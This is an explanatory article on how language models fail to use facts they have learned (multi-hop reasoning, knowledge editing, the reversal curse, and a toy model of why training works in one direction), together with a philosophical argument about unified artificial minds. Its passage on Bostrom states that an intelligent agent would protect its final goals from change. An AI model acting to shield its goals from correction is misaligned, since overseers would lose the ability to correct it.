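# Knowledge That Fails to Propagate Through Language Models' Behavior and Related Beliefs

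## How a language model stores and uses a fact

A language model can learn a fact, repeat it correctly, and still answer other questions as if it didn't know the fact. Researchers call this a failure of knowledge to propagate. It matters to anyone who wants to correct or update a model. It also bears on the philosophical question of whether an artificial reasoner would have a unified mind, one that uses every fact it knows in everything it does.

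Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, illustrates the failure with a fictional woman, Lena Hart. After training teaches a model that she is now a citizen of Japan, the model answers "Japan" when asked which country she is a citizen of. But when asked who her country's head of state is, it names the head of state of her old country.

Lena Hart is an illustration, but Shi's logs contain similar outputs. After training on the false statement that gelato comes from Portugal, the open model Qwen2.5-7B still gave Rome as the capital of the country where gelato originated. After training on the statement that the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a Latvian citizen, it gave "Latvia" as the official language of her country, repeating the new fact where the answer should have been a language. Three models with seven or eight billion weights gave the new fact correctly 97 to 100 percent of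 the time, but they correctly answered about 30 percent of the questions that required using that fact to work out something else.

### Where a fact can be

A language model takes in text split into tokens (words, pieces of words and special characters) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A program picks one token, often the most probable, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Saying that a model knows the capital of France means, roughly, that it gives "Paris" a high probability after the words "The capital of France is". This is a weak sense of knowing, because a high probability after one wording guarantees little about the probabilities after another. Nothing in the training procedure sets up a table with a row for France that the model would have to use for every question about the country.

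The fact behind such a prediction can come from the model's weights or its context. The weights are the billions of numbers set during training, and they hold the model's lasting knowledge. The context is the text the model is currently processing, including the prompt and whatever the model has written so far. If a user types that Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan, the fact enters the context but the weights don't change, so a new conversation starts without it. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tests models on facts supplied by the prompt, the weights, or both. It counts a fact as present in the weights only if the model answers a direct question about it, which is the usual standard in this field.

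Facts enter the weights in three main ways. The first is pretraining, the long initial training on general text, which for a large model runs to a trillion tokens or more. At every position, the model gives some probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and training adjusts the weights to lower −log *p*, which makes that token more probable. A well-known fact appears in thousands of pretraining documents, in many wordings and next to many related facts.

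Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller body of text, usually by the same rule. The fact now appears in a much narrower range of contexts. Shi's basic procedure trains on one sentence and six paraphrases of it, forty times. The paraphrases should keep the model from learning only a string of words, but what it learns still depends partly on how the fact is worded. For example, a model trained on "A is B" often cannot produce A when given B, a failure known as the reversal curse.

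Knowledge editing changes one stored fact in a trained model without retraining the whole model. It overlaps with fine-tuning, because some editing methods fine-tune the model on that one fact. Others, such as AlphaEdit in Shi's comparison, change the weights of particular early layers where the model seems to store information about the fact's subject.

For some time, researchers judged an edit mainly by asking the model for the edited fact. *MQuAKE* (2023) proposed also testing the edit's consequences with questions that chain the edited fact to others. The chains can be odd. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) reproduces a benchmark case that makes Fernando Santos a British citizen and Emmerson Mnangagwa the British head of state, then asks who is the head of state of the country where Santos holds citizenship.

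### One pass upward through the layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and the smaller open models used in many of these experiments have about 30. For every token in the text, the model maintains a running internal state, which is a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this state the residual stream and gives its length as hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in.

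A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, by taking something from the states of earlier tokens and adding it to the state of the present one. The feed-forward part then works on each token's state separately. With *h*ₗ for the state after layer *l*, *a*ₗ for what attention adds there and *m*ₗ for what the feed-forward part adds, the account in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) comes down to one line:

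*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + *a*ₗ + *m*ₗ

At the top of the stack the model converts the final state of the last token into probabilities for the next one.

Facts seem to have rough locations in a model's stack of layers. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) draws on earlier work that places them mostly in the feed-forward parts of a few neighboring layers. On this account, when a model recalls who directed *Jaws*, its internal state already represents the film and "director" by the time it reaches a layer whose weights hold the fact. That layer then adds a representation of Steven Spielberg. This is simplified, since a model may store a fact in more than one place.

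A language model's layers run in a fixed order, so layer 10 can use anything that layers 1 to 9 have added, but nothing that layer 20 will add. If the name Spielberg emerges only at layer 20, and the weights that link Spielberg to his birth year are in layer 10, the model has both facts but cannot join them in that pass. Attention cannot get around this, because it carries information to later tokens and up through the layers, never down. A longer prompt does not help either. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that more input makes the computation wider but not deeper.

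Information from a language model's upper layers can return to its lower layers only through the tokens the model produces. Each new token becomes input at the lowest layer and passes through every layer again. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) calculate how much information a token can carry in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*. A choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, while the state behind that choice consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Most of what the upper layers computed therefore never reaches the lower layers. For a question about a film director, though, 17 bits per token is enough, because a name takes only a few tokens.

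Some models released in 2026 run some of their layers more than once per token. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) describes a model that runs its middle layers three times for every token, and *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) reports a similar design from the Chinese company Z.ai. Looping should reduce the problem of order, because layer 10 can use a result from layer 20 on the second round if both layers are inside the loop. The pass is longer, but its length still doesn't depend on the difficulty of the question.

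It is harder to establish whether the strongest commercial models loop. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats the design of OpenAI's Astra partly as a matter of rumor. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *万字详解GPT-6 Astra* (2026), reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, the account above still broadly holds for them.

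### Latent and written reasoning

One question in the test by Detkov and colleagues is what year the director of *Jaws* was born. Answering it requires two facts: Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*, and he was born in 1946. Researchers call each fact the model must use to reach the answer a hop, so this is a two-hop question. Spielberg is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but isn't named in the question.

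A model can get from *Jaws* to its director's birth year, 1946, in two ways. One is written reasoning, also called chain of thought, in which the model first writes that Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws* and then that he was born in 1946. By the time it has to produce the year, Spielberg's name is in the context and has entered at the bottom layer, so the model only has to answer a one-hop question of the kind it answers well. *Turbo Connection* (2026) describes chain of thought as a way of passing information from higher layers to lower ones, one token at a time.

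Latent reasoning happens inside the network, with no intermediate steps written out. To test for it, experimenters ask the model for only the answer. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), for example, asks for a birth year without having the model name the person first. The model must then look up the person, and then the birth year, before it produces the first token of the answer.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced how language models correctly answer two-hop prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For questions that Meta's 32-layer LLaMA 2 7B answered correctly, they could recover the bridge entity from the state at the end of the first description (here, the word "Imagine") in 56 percent of cases, and it first appeared at about layer 9 on average. They could recover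 the answer from the state at the last word of the prompt in 73 percent of cases, and it first appeared at about layer 16. So the first hop happens in the lower layers, attention carries the result to the end of the prompt, and higher layers do the second hop. Because recovery failed in the remaining cases, the model may also use other routes.

The number of layers limits how many such steps a model can perform in one forward pass. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) cites a finding that a complete two-step chain needs at least two or three layers. Models have many more than that, so depth is rarely the obstacle for two hops. The upper layers must also be able to use the bridge entity in the form the lower layers produce. This condition is harder to meet, and facts learned by fine-tuning often don't meet it.

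### How researchers look inside

Researchers use two kinds of tool to study what happens at layer 9. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states. Researchers collect states from many prompts, label each one with a property (say, whether the statement in the prompt is true), and fit a weighted sum of the state's numbers that separates the labels. If the probe also works on new prompts, the information is present in the state, though the model may not use it.

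Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in an internal state. Researchers copy a state from one place or run of the network into another and check whether the output changes. If a state taken from a prompt about a different film makes the model give a different director's birth year, that state carried the bridge entity, in this case the director.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran a similar experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly gives Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the parts of its internal state that represented Texas with those that represented California, which they had identified from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". It had therefore been using Texas as an intermediate step. They also found that the model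 used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, so even in this clear case it did not rely on latent reasoning alone.

### Why the facts are often invented

Shortcuts are the main reason so many of these experiments use fictional people. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, studied prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. A correct answer to a question about famous people is hard to interpret because a document in the pretraining text may have stated it directly. The model would then have recalled one fact rather than combined two. Nobody can search a pretraining corpus thoroughly enough to rule out this shortcut.

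Biran and colleagues discarded a question if the model could answer it with part of the wording removed, for instance if it completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with Yoko Ono. This filter removes questions the model can answer by loosely associating the song with the widow, but it misses those the model can answer because it has memorized the full sentence.

Inventing the facts is a stronger way to ensure that the model hasn't already seen the answer in training. Balesni and colleagues made up 693 pairs of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For the pairs held back for testing, the model learned the two facts separately and never saw the combined question, which here is where Russ's spouse was born. If it answers many such questions correctly, well above chance, it must have combined the facts. Detkov and colleagues replace real names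 in the prompt with invented ones, so the model can't rely on facts stored in its weights. Editing a real fact to make it false, for example changing gelato's origin to Portugal, serves much the same purpose because hardly any document discusses the false version.

Balesni and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of this method. The model has to learn invented facts through fine-tuning, from a few dozen stock phrasings, without the surrounding mentions that a real person would have across a trillion tokens of pretraining. It may fail to combine these facts because it cannot combine facts stored in its weights, or only because it learned these ones in an artificial way.

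## The argument that an artificial reasoner would have a unified mind

People also know things that make no difference to what they feel or do. Someone may sincerely believe that flying is safe and still grip the armrest in terror. D'Arms and Jacobson (2003), in *The significance of recalcitrant emotion (or, anti-quasijudgmentalism)*, called an emotion recalcitrant when it persists despite the person's conflicting judgment. Grzankowski (2020), in *Navigating Recalcitrant Emotions*, describes a man who dreams that his partner was nasty to him and is angry with her in the morning, though he knows it was a dream. Desires can persist in the same way. A woman who has just checked that the stove is off may want to check it again.

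One explanation of these cases leads to a prediction about machines. If fear comes from a part of the mind that cannot consult what the person believes, then a reasoner without such divisions should never fear or want anything because of a claim it knows to be false. In steps, the argument runs:

1. People keep fears and desires they know to be unfounded because the systems that produce these states have only partial access to what the person believes.
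2. An artificial reasoner has no such partitions. Everything it knows is available to everything it does.
3. So any motivation of an artificial reasoner that rests on a mistake disappears once the reasoner knows the facts.

This is the integrated-agent argument. This version is a reconstruction, since no single published work seems to contain all three steps, although the literature contains claims similar to each.

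Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity*, comes closest to the integrated-agent argument as a whole. He argues that people evolved to believe that each of them is a single, lasting self, because their minds evolved to keep one organism and its offspring alive. A fear of extinction comes with that belief. Philosophy alone does not remove the belief, and Shanahan thinks very few people, if any, have lost it even after decades of mental training. An artificial intelligence without our biological history could lose it, and its motives would then be unlike ours. For instance, he sees no reason to expect it to want to reproduce or modify itself. Both arguments hold that an artificial mind could lose a motivation that rests on a mistake, even though people cannot. But Shanahan attributes the difficulty in people to a built-in idea of the self, while the integrated-agent argument attributes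 it to a barrier between feeling and belief.

### Modules

A stick half under water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight, as D'Arms and Jacobson remark. A common explanation is that vision works on its own inputs and cannot draw on the rest of what the person knows. Philosophers call such a mental system a module, and they call its isolation informational encapsulation. Pendoley (2023), in *Stubborn emotions, stubborn beliefs*, traces this test for a module to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and describes how others apply it to emotion, though she rejects their conclusion. On their view, fear also comes from a system that cannot use the person's beliefs. The frightened passenger resembles someone looking at the stick, because one mental state keeps presenting the flight as dangerous while another presents it as safe.

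Beliefs seem to work quite differently. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, called them "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. He contrasted them with states that help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. One of his examples was an experiment by the vision scientist Béla Julesz, in which people looked at two patterns of random dots, one with each eye. The patterns were identical except that a section of one was shifted sideways. People saw that section in front of the rest or behind it, and could not say why. Their visual systems had presumably registered the shift, but this information could lead only to beliefs about depth and perhaps a few other visual features. If an experimenter had told them about the shift, they could have used that belief to reason about almost anything.

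Some evidence from neuroscience supports a separate route to fear. Majeed's *What Not to Make of Recalcitrant Emotions* draws on the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who described two paths by which a sight or sound can set off an emotion. The faster one runs from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, straight to the amygdala, which plays a part in fear. It works before the person is conscious of the stimulus. The slower one goes through the cortex. A woman who is sure that snakes don't frighten her may therefore recoil from one before she has had time to judge what it is. This accounts well for a sudden fright but less well for a fear that lasts through a ten-hour flight, when the passenger has plenty of time to think about accident rates.

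### Explanations of recalcitrance that do without modules

Pendoley points out that emotions often respond to news, which they would rarely do if they had no access to belief. A student who thought she had failed an exam feels relief when she learns that she passed. Someone who is angry because they think their car was stolen often stops being angry when they learn that it wasn't. A defender of modules can reply that emotions have partial access to belief, as in premise 1. But the defender then has to explain why news about the exam changes how the student feels but statistics about flying don't reduce the fear of it.

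Pendoley also objects that ordinary beliefs can be as stubborn as emotions, and this objection matters more for machines. She cites a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert in which people read invented news reports about a warehouse fire. One report stated that the room where the fire started contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. A correction, given either immediately or at the end of the series, stated that there were none. More than 90 percent of the readers remembered and accepted the correction, yet 90 percent still relied on the paint and gas when answering questions about the fire.

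This resembles the case of Lena Hart, whose new citizenship the model could state but did not use. The readers had no stake in the warehouse, so a module for fear or anger is an unlikely cause. But they may not have noticed that they were relying on a claim they had rejected, so the result is weaker evidence than a fear that someone recognizes as unfounded. Pendoley also cites a 1975 study by Batson in which people must have noticed the conflict. Some participants who believed that Jesus was the son of God read an invented article about new evidence against it, and those who accepted the article believed it more strongly afterward that he was. This evidence is shakier, because some later studies failed to reproduce this "backfire effect" and others found it only in particular circumstances.

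In other cases the person's fear may be reasonable. D'Arms and Jacobson consider the possibility that an anxious flyer has panic attacks on planes and is afraid of those. Pendoley imagines someone who has just checked the stove but remembers a day when she did the same and still left a knob on. She has good reason to believe that the stove is off and some reason to fear that it isn't. Even a small risk can justify a precaution if the outcome would be terrible and the precaution takes little effort. A perfectly unified mind would keep fears like these, because its other beliefs support them.

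Majeed also allows that fear of a neighbor's dog may rest on an unconscious judgment that the dog is dangerous, which contradicts the conscious judgment that it is not. The conflict would then be between two judgments, and some philosophers hold that belief itself comes in separate fragments. What explains recalcitrant emotions is still unsettled, and Synthese's *Emotional Recalcitrance*, a call for papers with a deadline in January 2027, lists it as a possible topic.

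This uncertainty weakens the argument about machines. Leaving modules out of an artificial mind removes recalcitrance only if nothing else causes it. If a stored belief can fail to affect reasoning that depends on it, as the warehouse experiment suggests, then an artificial reasoner without anything like an amygdala could still have that failure, and premise 2 has to rule it out too.

### Reasons to expect no partitions in a machine

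One reason an artificial reasoner might have a unified mind is that its designers don't have to copy the results of human evolution. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, lists modules that researchers have proposed for the human mind, including fear, jealousy and disgust. He suggests that a digital copy of a human brain might have to edit out its biases, while a mind built from scratch "might never have the biases in the first place". It might not need boredom either. Sotala mostly discusses errors of reasoning here, but the same point applies to recalcitrant fears.

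Sotala's paper also gives a reason to doubt that an artificial reasoner would have a unified mind. He expects digital minds to design new modules for themselves, such as one that perceives computer code roughly as the visual cortex perceives objects, because a specialized system is much more effective at its own kind of problem than a general one. By a module he means only a specialized part, which could in principle consult everything the mind knows. But much of its efficiency would come from ignoring most possibilities, so a designer who wants speed has some reason to restrict what it consults.

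Shanahan gives a reason for unity that does not depend on evolution. He suggests that creative, open-ended thought may require an architecture that can focus a vast number of parallel processes on a single problem, and that any such architecture forms an integrated whole. If so, a badly divided mind would not be very intelligent. He offers this only as a plausible claim, and people complicate it, since they can think creatively and still fear flying when they know it is safe.

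Bostrom touches on the question in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had argued that advanced AI systems would probably have certain "basic drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests a tug that willpower can resist only some of the time. He compares these goals to filing a tax return, which most people have good reason to do but no drive to do. A person who learns that she doesn't have to file this year stops intending to, with no leftover urge. Premise 2 implies that all of an artificial reasoner's belief-dependent motivations are like this. Bostrom does not go that far, and elsewhere in the paper he allows that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational about means and ends in every domain.

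Sotala, Shanahan and Bostrom were writing about machines that did not yet exist, and they argued from what a designer could leave out or what intelligence might require. In today's language models, training rather than the designers determined which facts affect which tasks, so experiments are needed to find out whether these models have partitions.

### How much unity the argument needs

A mind could be unified to different degrees. The extreme case is full inference, in which a mind immediately draws every consequence of what it knows. Such a mind would know whether White can force a win as soon as it learned the rules of chess. No person or machine is like this. Stich observes that people do not draw every logically possible inference from their beliefs, but he does not take this to show that their beliefs are isolated from one another.

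General access is a more modest condition, which requires that the mind can use any stored fact in any task. Stich gives the example of a linguist who believes that her language has a certain grammatical rule, and that Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken if it does. She can conclude that Chomsky is seriously mistaken. An ordinary speaker might share her opinion about what the rule would mean for Chomsky, and her language system might store the rule without her believing that her language has it. She cannot draw the conclusion, because she can use the stored rule only for tasks such as understanding sentences and judging their grammar.

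A mind might also have only repair on reflection, meaning that it resolves a conflict once it considers both sides together. Grzankowski describes someone who is afraid when she sees a large, brightly colored snake, but calms down when she recognizes the pattern of a harmless species that mimics venomous ones. Recalcitrant fears persist even on reflection. The passenger is still afraid when she has both her fear and the safety of flying in mind.

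Premise 2 requires general access. Full inference would also support the conclusion, but no real machine could satisfy it. Repair on reflection is too weak. It shows only that mistaken motivations disappear once the reasoner thinks them through, and a reasoner might know a fact for years without considering it alongside the motivation it undermines. With general access, the process that produces a motivation can use the relevant fact every time it runs. The argument still has to assume that the process does use it, but the inference is often as short as the one from "this dog is harmless" to "there is no need to cross the street".

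### Goals that rest on no fact

If an artificial reasoner does have general access, the argument applies to only some of its motivations. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, uses the example of a machine whose final goal, the thing it wants for its own sake, is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine wants to mine ore only because it believes that mining will get it raw materials, so it will stop if it learns that it already has all the metal it can use. But its desire for paperclips doesn't depend on any belief about them, so there is no false belief to correct.

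Unity alone therefore does not refute Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He expects an intelligent agent to change its subgoals routinely as it learns more, but to protect its final goals from change, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He adds that even if some beliefs could motivate an agent by themselves, a strong enough standing desire could override them.

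Bostrom and Petersen discuss a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that happens on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. Parfit stipulates that no false belief causes this choice. One may well call the man irrational, but giving him more facts, or better access to the ones he has, would not change his preference.

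A goal can also originate in a mistaken belief without depending on it. Suppose programmers give a machine the goal of maximizing smiles because they wrongly assume that smiles go with happiness. The machine can learn that the programmers were wrong, and apply that knowledge in everything it does, and still have every reason it had before to pursue smiles.

Petersen thinks that facts affect final goals more than this suggests. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves many questions open, such as whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper. Nobody could program all the answers in advance, so the machine would have to work out for itself what its final goal is. This raises a dilemma that Petersen connects with David Hume. If the machine revises its goal to meet some standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal, and if there is no standard, the revision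 is arbitrary. Petersen proposes that the standard is overall coherence among the machine's beliefs and goals, which he considers too formal to count as a goal itself. For example, a machine that believes a certain material doesn't exist cannot coherently aim to make paperclips out of it.

If Petersen is right, a unified reasoner's knowledge would help settle the details of its final goals. It is less clear that this knowledge would ever make the reasoner give up a final goal. Petersen cites Allan Gibbard's objection that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximize suffering. His case for ethical machines also relies on the claim that any superintelligence will have certain further beliefs that, together with coherence, lead to ethical behavior.

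Petersen also uses Sharon Street's version of the Tuesday case, in which a woman called Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on anesthetic. She knows she will want to cancel when Tuesday comes, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. Petersen takes this as a sign that she is not a single coherent agent. But Hortense's conflict arises because her preferences change on Tuesdays, and a machine that always wanted paperclips would not have that conflict.

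Some philosophers believe that there are moral facts which motivate anyone who fully understands them. With general access, these facts would influence everything a reasoner did. Bostrom answers that an agent might be excellent at planning and still lack what it needs to understand them. General access would not help such an agent, because it only lets a mind use facts it already has.

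## Facts learned in one direction only: the reversal curse

In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure and tested it systematically in *The Reversal Curse*. It is the simplest case of knowledge that fails to propagate, because the model only has to reverse a fact it already has, without combining it with a second one.

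Their main experiment used celebrities that GPT-4 invented, each with a name and a description. For 30 of them, every training sentence put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, every sentence put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences and then asked it about the facts in new wordings.

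Accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the name or the description came first in the training sentences. When the description came first, the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, gave the right name for a description 96.7 percent of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1 percent of the time. When the name came first, the model gave the right description for a name 50 percent of the time and never gave the right name for a description. The 50 percent score is partly due to the requirement that answers match exactly, which is harder for a description than for a name.

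A model could also have learned the reverse direction too weakly for the right name to become its top answer. To check this, Berglund and colleagues gave descriptions to twelve fine-tuned models of four sizes and compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no statistically significant difference in any of the models, so learning a fact in one order had no detectable effect on the other. In eleven of the twelve, the right name was slightly less probable than the random one.

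This design excludes several explanations. The people were invented, so the model's accuracy in the trained direction shows that it had learned the facts from these sentences. The training text also included 30 more people whose facts appeared in both orders, so the model had examples of the pattern to learn. The result was the same with more paraphrases, other training settings and another family of models. GPT-3 also reversed nearly all of these statements when they were in the prompt, which shows that it understood the word "is".

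### Real people and their parents

The experiment with invented celebrities could not rule out fine-tuning on short, artificial sentences as the cause of the failure. Berglund and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4, without fine-tuning, about the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It identified a parent 79 percent of the time, which gave the researchers 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for a child, it named the celebrity in only 33 percent of the pairs.

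The second figure covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so in about two thirds of these pairs it could name the parent but not the child. The scoring was also generous, because the researchers asked each question ten times and counted it as correct if at least one answer was right.

The test's weakness is that nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on. That text may include many documents that mention Tom Cruise and then his mother, but few that mention her first. GPT-4's 33 percent may come largely from well-known parents who appeared before their children in the training text. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private people. Berglund and colleagues checked for this by testing Meta's Llama-1 models, which had no such training, and found the same asymmetry.

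Newer models can still have the problem. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, an open model Google released in 2025, on the invented celebrities and two other sets of invented facts. After ordinary training, the model's accuracy in the reverse direction was near zero. Questions about real celebrities would be a weaker test of the strongest commercial models, which may have read the facts in both orders.

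### Evidence from training from scratch and from influence functions

Models also fail to reverse facts they learned in their initial training, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the failure. *Physics of Language Models* trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and then gave six details, such as date of birth, university and employer. The study next trained the models on questions that gave details about a person and asked for the name, but these questions covered only half of the people. On the other half, the models' accuracy was near zero, even when the question gave all six details and asked only for a first name.

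Accuracy did not improve with larger models, with fifty times as many people, or with five biographies per person in which the sentences were shuffled and each began with the person's full name. It rose only when the biographies gave some details before the name. The training text then contained the order that the question required, so the models no longer had to reverse anything.

The same paper includes a less controlled test on GPT-4. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, the model produced the next sentence correctly 65.9 percent of the time and the preceding one 0.8 percent. People also find a memorized text harder to recite backward, so this result alone would not be very surprising. The biographies are stronger evidence because they test facts about people rather than the order of sentences in a novel.

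In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result without testing a model's answers. They used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of a particular output would change if a particular document had more weight in training. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the documents with the most influence on the probability of the name consistently mentioned the presidency before Washington.

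They then wrote training sentences about an imaginary country whose first president was Zorald Pfaff. Rewording a sentence hardly changed its influence as long as his name came after the office. Putting his name first reduced the influence considerably. Deleting the words "first President of the Republic of Astrobia" from the name-first sentence did not change its influence, so that sentence made "Zorald Pfaff" a little more likely as a string of words but did not help connect him to the presidency.

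The effect also appears in translation. One passage of English sentences, each followed by its Chinese translation, had an influence of 0.116 on a 52-billion-parameter model's translation from English to Chinese. When the Chinese came before the English, the influence fell to 0.030, not much above the 0.020 for the Chinese text alone.

Grosse and colleagues warn that influence functions only approximate what happens close to the model's final weights, so the method could miss reversals that emerge over a long period of training. They also suggest that the reversal curse arises because a model processes the words it has read from its lower layers upward, but forms the details of the word it is about to produce in its upper layers. Reading "George Washington" and producing it would then depend on different weights, and changing one set would not directly change the other.

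### A toy model of the failure

A model much simpler than a transformer shows why ordinary training can work in only one direction. Suppose that each word has a fixed vector, a list of numbers, and that the model predicts the next word from the current word alone. Its only trainable part is a table of numbers, the matrix *W*. The score of word *y* after word *x* is

*x*ᵀ*Wy*

where *x* and *y* stand for the two words' vectors. The model turns scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum over the whole vocabulary.

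Now train it on "*a* then *b*". As in a real language model, the training step lowers −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of *b* after *a*. Differentiating this with respect to *W* shows that the step adds

η*a*(*b* − *m*)ᵀ

to *W*. Here η is the size of the step, and *m* is the average of all the word vectors, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each word after *a*. The step pushes the prediction after *a* toward *b* and away from whatever the model predicted before.

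Multiplying this change by the vectors on either side gives its effect on the two scores:

- *b* after *a* changes by η(*a*·*a*)((*b* − *m*)·*b*)
- *a* after *b* changes by η(*b*·*a*)((*b* − *m*)·*a*)

The reverse score contains the factor *b*·*a*, which is zero if the two vectors are at right angles. Suppose there are 1,000 words, all with vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, and the untrained model assigns them equal probability. With η = 1, one training step on "*a* then *b*" raises the score of *b* after *a* by 0.999 and leaves the score of *a* after *b* unchanged. The scores of all other words after *b* also stay the same, so the probability of *a* after *b* remains 1 in 1,000 however many times the step is repeated.

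Real word vectors are not exactly at right angles, but a small overlap makes little difference. If the cosine of the angle between *a* and *b* is *c*, the change in the reverse score is roughly *c*² times the change in the forward score, at least early in training. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/64, so the reverse score would change by about 1/4,000 as much.

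Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved results of this kind for the same scoring rule, with random vectors that are only nearly at right angles. Their training set contains many pairs in both orders and one pair in a single order. They show that, with high probability and at every moment of training,

*L*ʳᵉᵛ(*t*) / *L*ʳᵉᵛ(0) ≥ (*L*(*t*) / *L*(0))^ε

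where *L* is the average loss, −log *p*, on the training pairs, and *L*ʳᵉᵛ is the loss on the missing reverse pair. The exponent ε can be as close to zero as one likes if the vectors are long enough. With ε = 0.01, for example, training could reduce the loss on the training pairs to a thousandth of its starting value, while the loss on the reverse pair would still be at least 93 percent of what it was.

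They also prove a version for one-layer transformers, under simplifying assumptions such as one token per name and weights that start at zero. As in the toy model, each update combines the input with the difference between the correct word and the prediction. With enough training, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the trained direction but never rises above chance in the reverse direction. Zhu and colleagues also trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in one order only. The model did no better than chance when tested on those 60 in the order it had not seen.

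Training should not treat every sentence as reversible. As Zhu and colleagues point out, a symmetric training rule might lead a model that reads "John is tall" to produce "tall is John". A good learner would have to work out which relations can be reversed and how the wording changes when they are. The toy model cannot do this, but its vectors are fixed, unlike a real model's.

### Stored but out of reach

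A model might fail the reverse questions even though it has the fact, because it cannot recall it when asked in that direction. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six open chat models on the invented celebrities and tested them with open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. After training on sentences that put the name first, the models could hardly ever supply the name for a description, scoring between 0.3 and 3.9 out of 100 for overlap with the right answer. But they picked the right name from the list 65 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

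The models apparently did this by starting from the names in the list. When Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the fact usually began with a name, even if the question had supplied a description. If Daphne Barrington is among the options, a model can recall her film from her name and check it against the question, without having to recall her name from the film. The result fits the toy model, since the language model uses only the direction it learned.

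Models trained on sentences that put the description first scored 85 to 94 when asked for the name that went with a description. But when the same question came with four names to choose from, they did about as well as guessing. One model wrote that Xavier Pendleton, one of the wrong options, had composed "Abyssal Melodies", and chose him. This would make sense if models tend to begin with names, because the training had not taught them to recall anything from a name.

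The multiple-choice results are harder to reconcile with the integrated-agent argument than the reversal failures are. A defender of the argument could say that "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" is a further conclusion that the model did not infer. The model would then lack full inference, which the argument does not require. But a model could also produce "Uriah Hawthorne" when asked who composed the piece and then fail to choose him from four names. Both questions required the same fact, and adding a list of options made it unusable. This is a failure of general access, which the argument assumes the model has.

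### Models that learn to reverse

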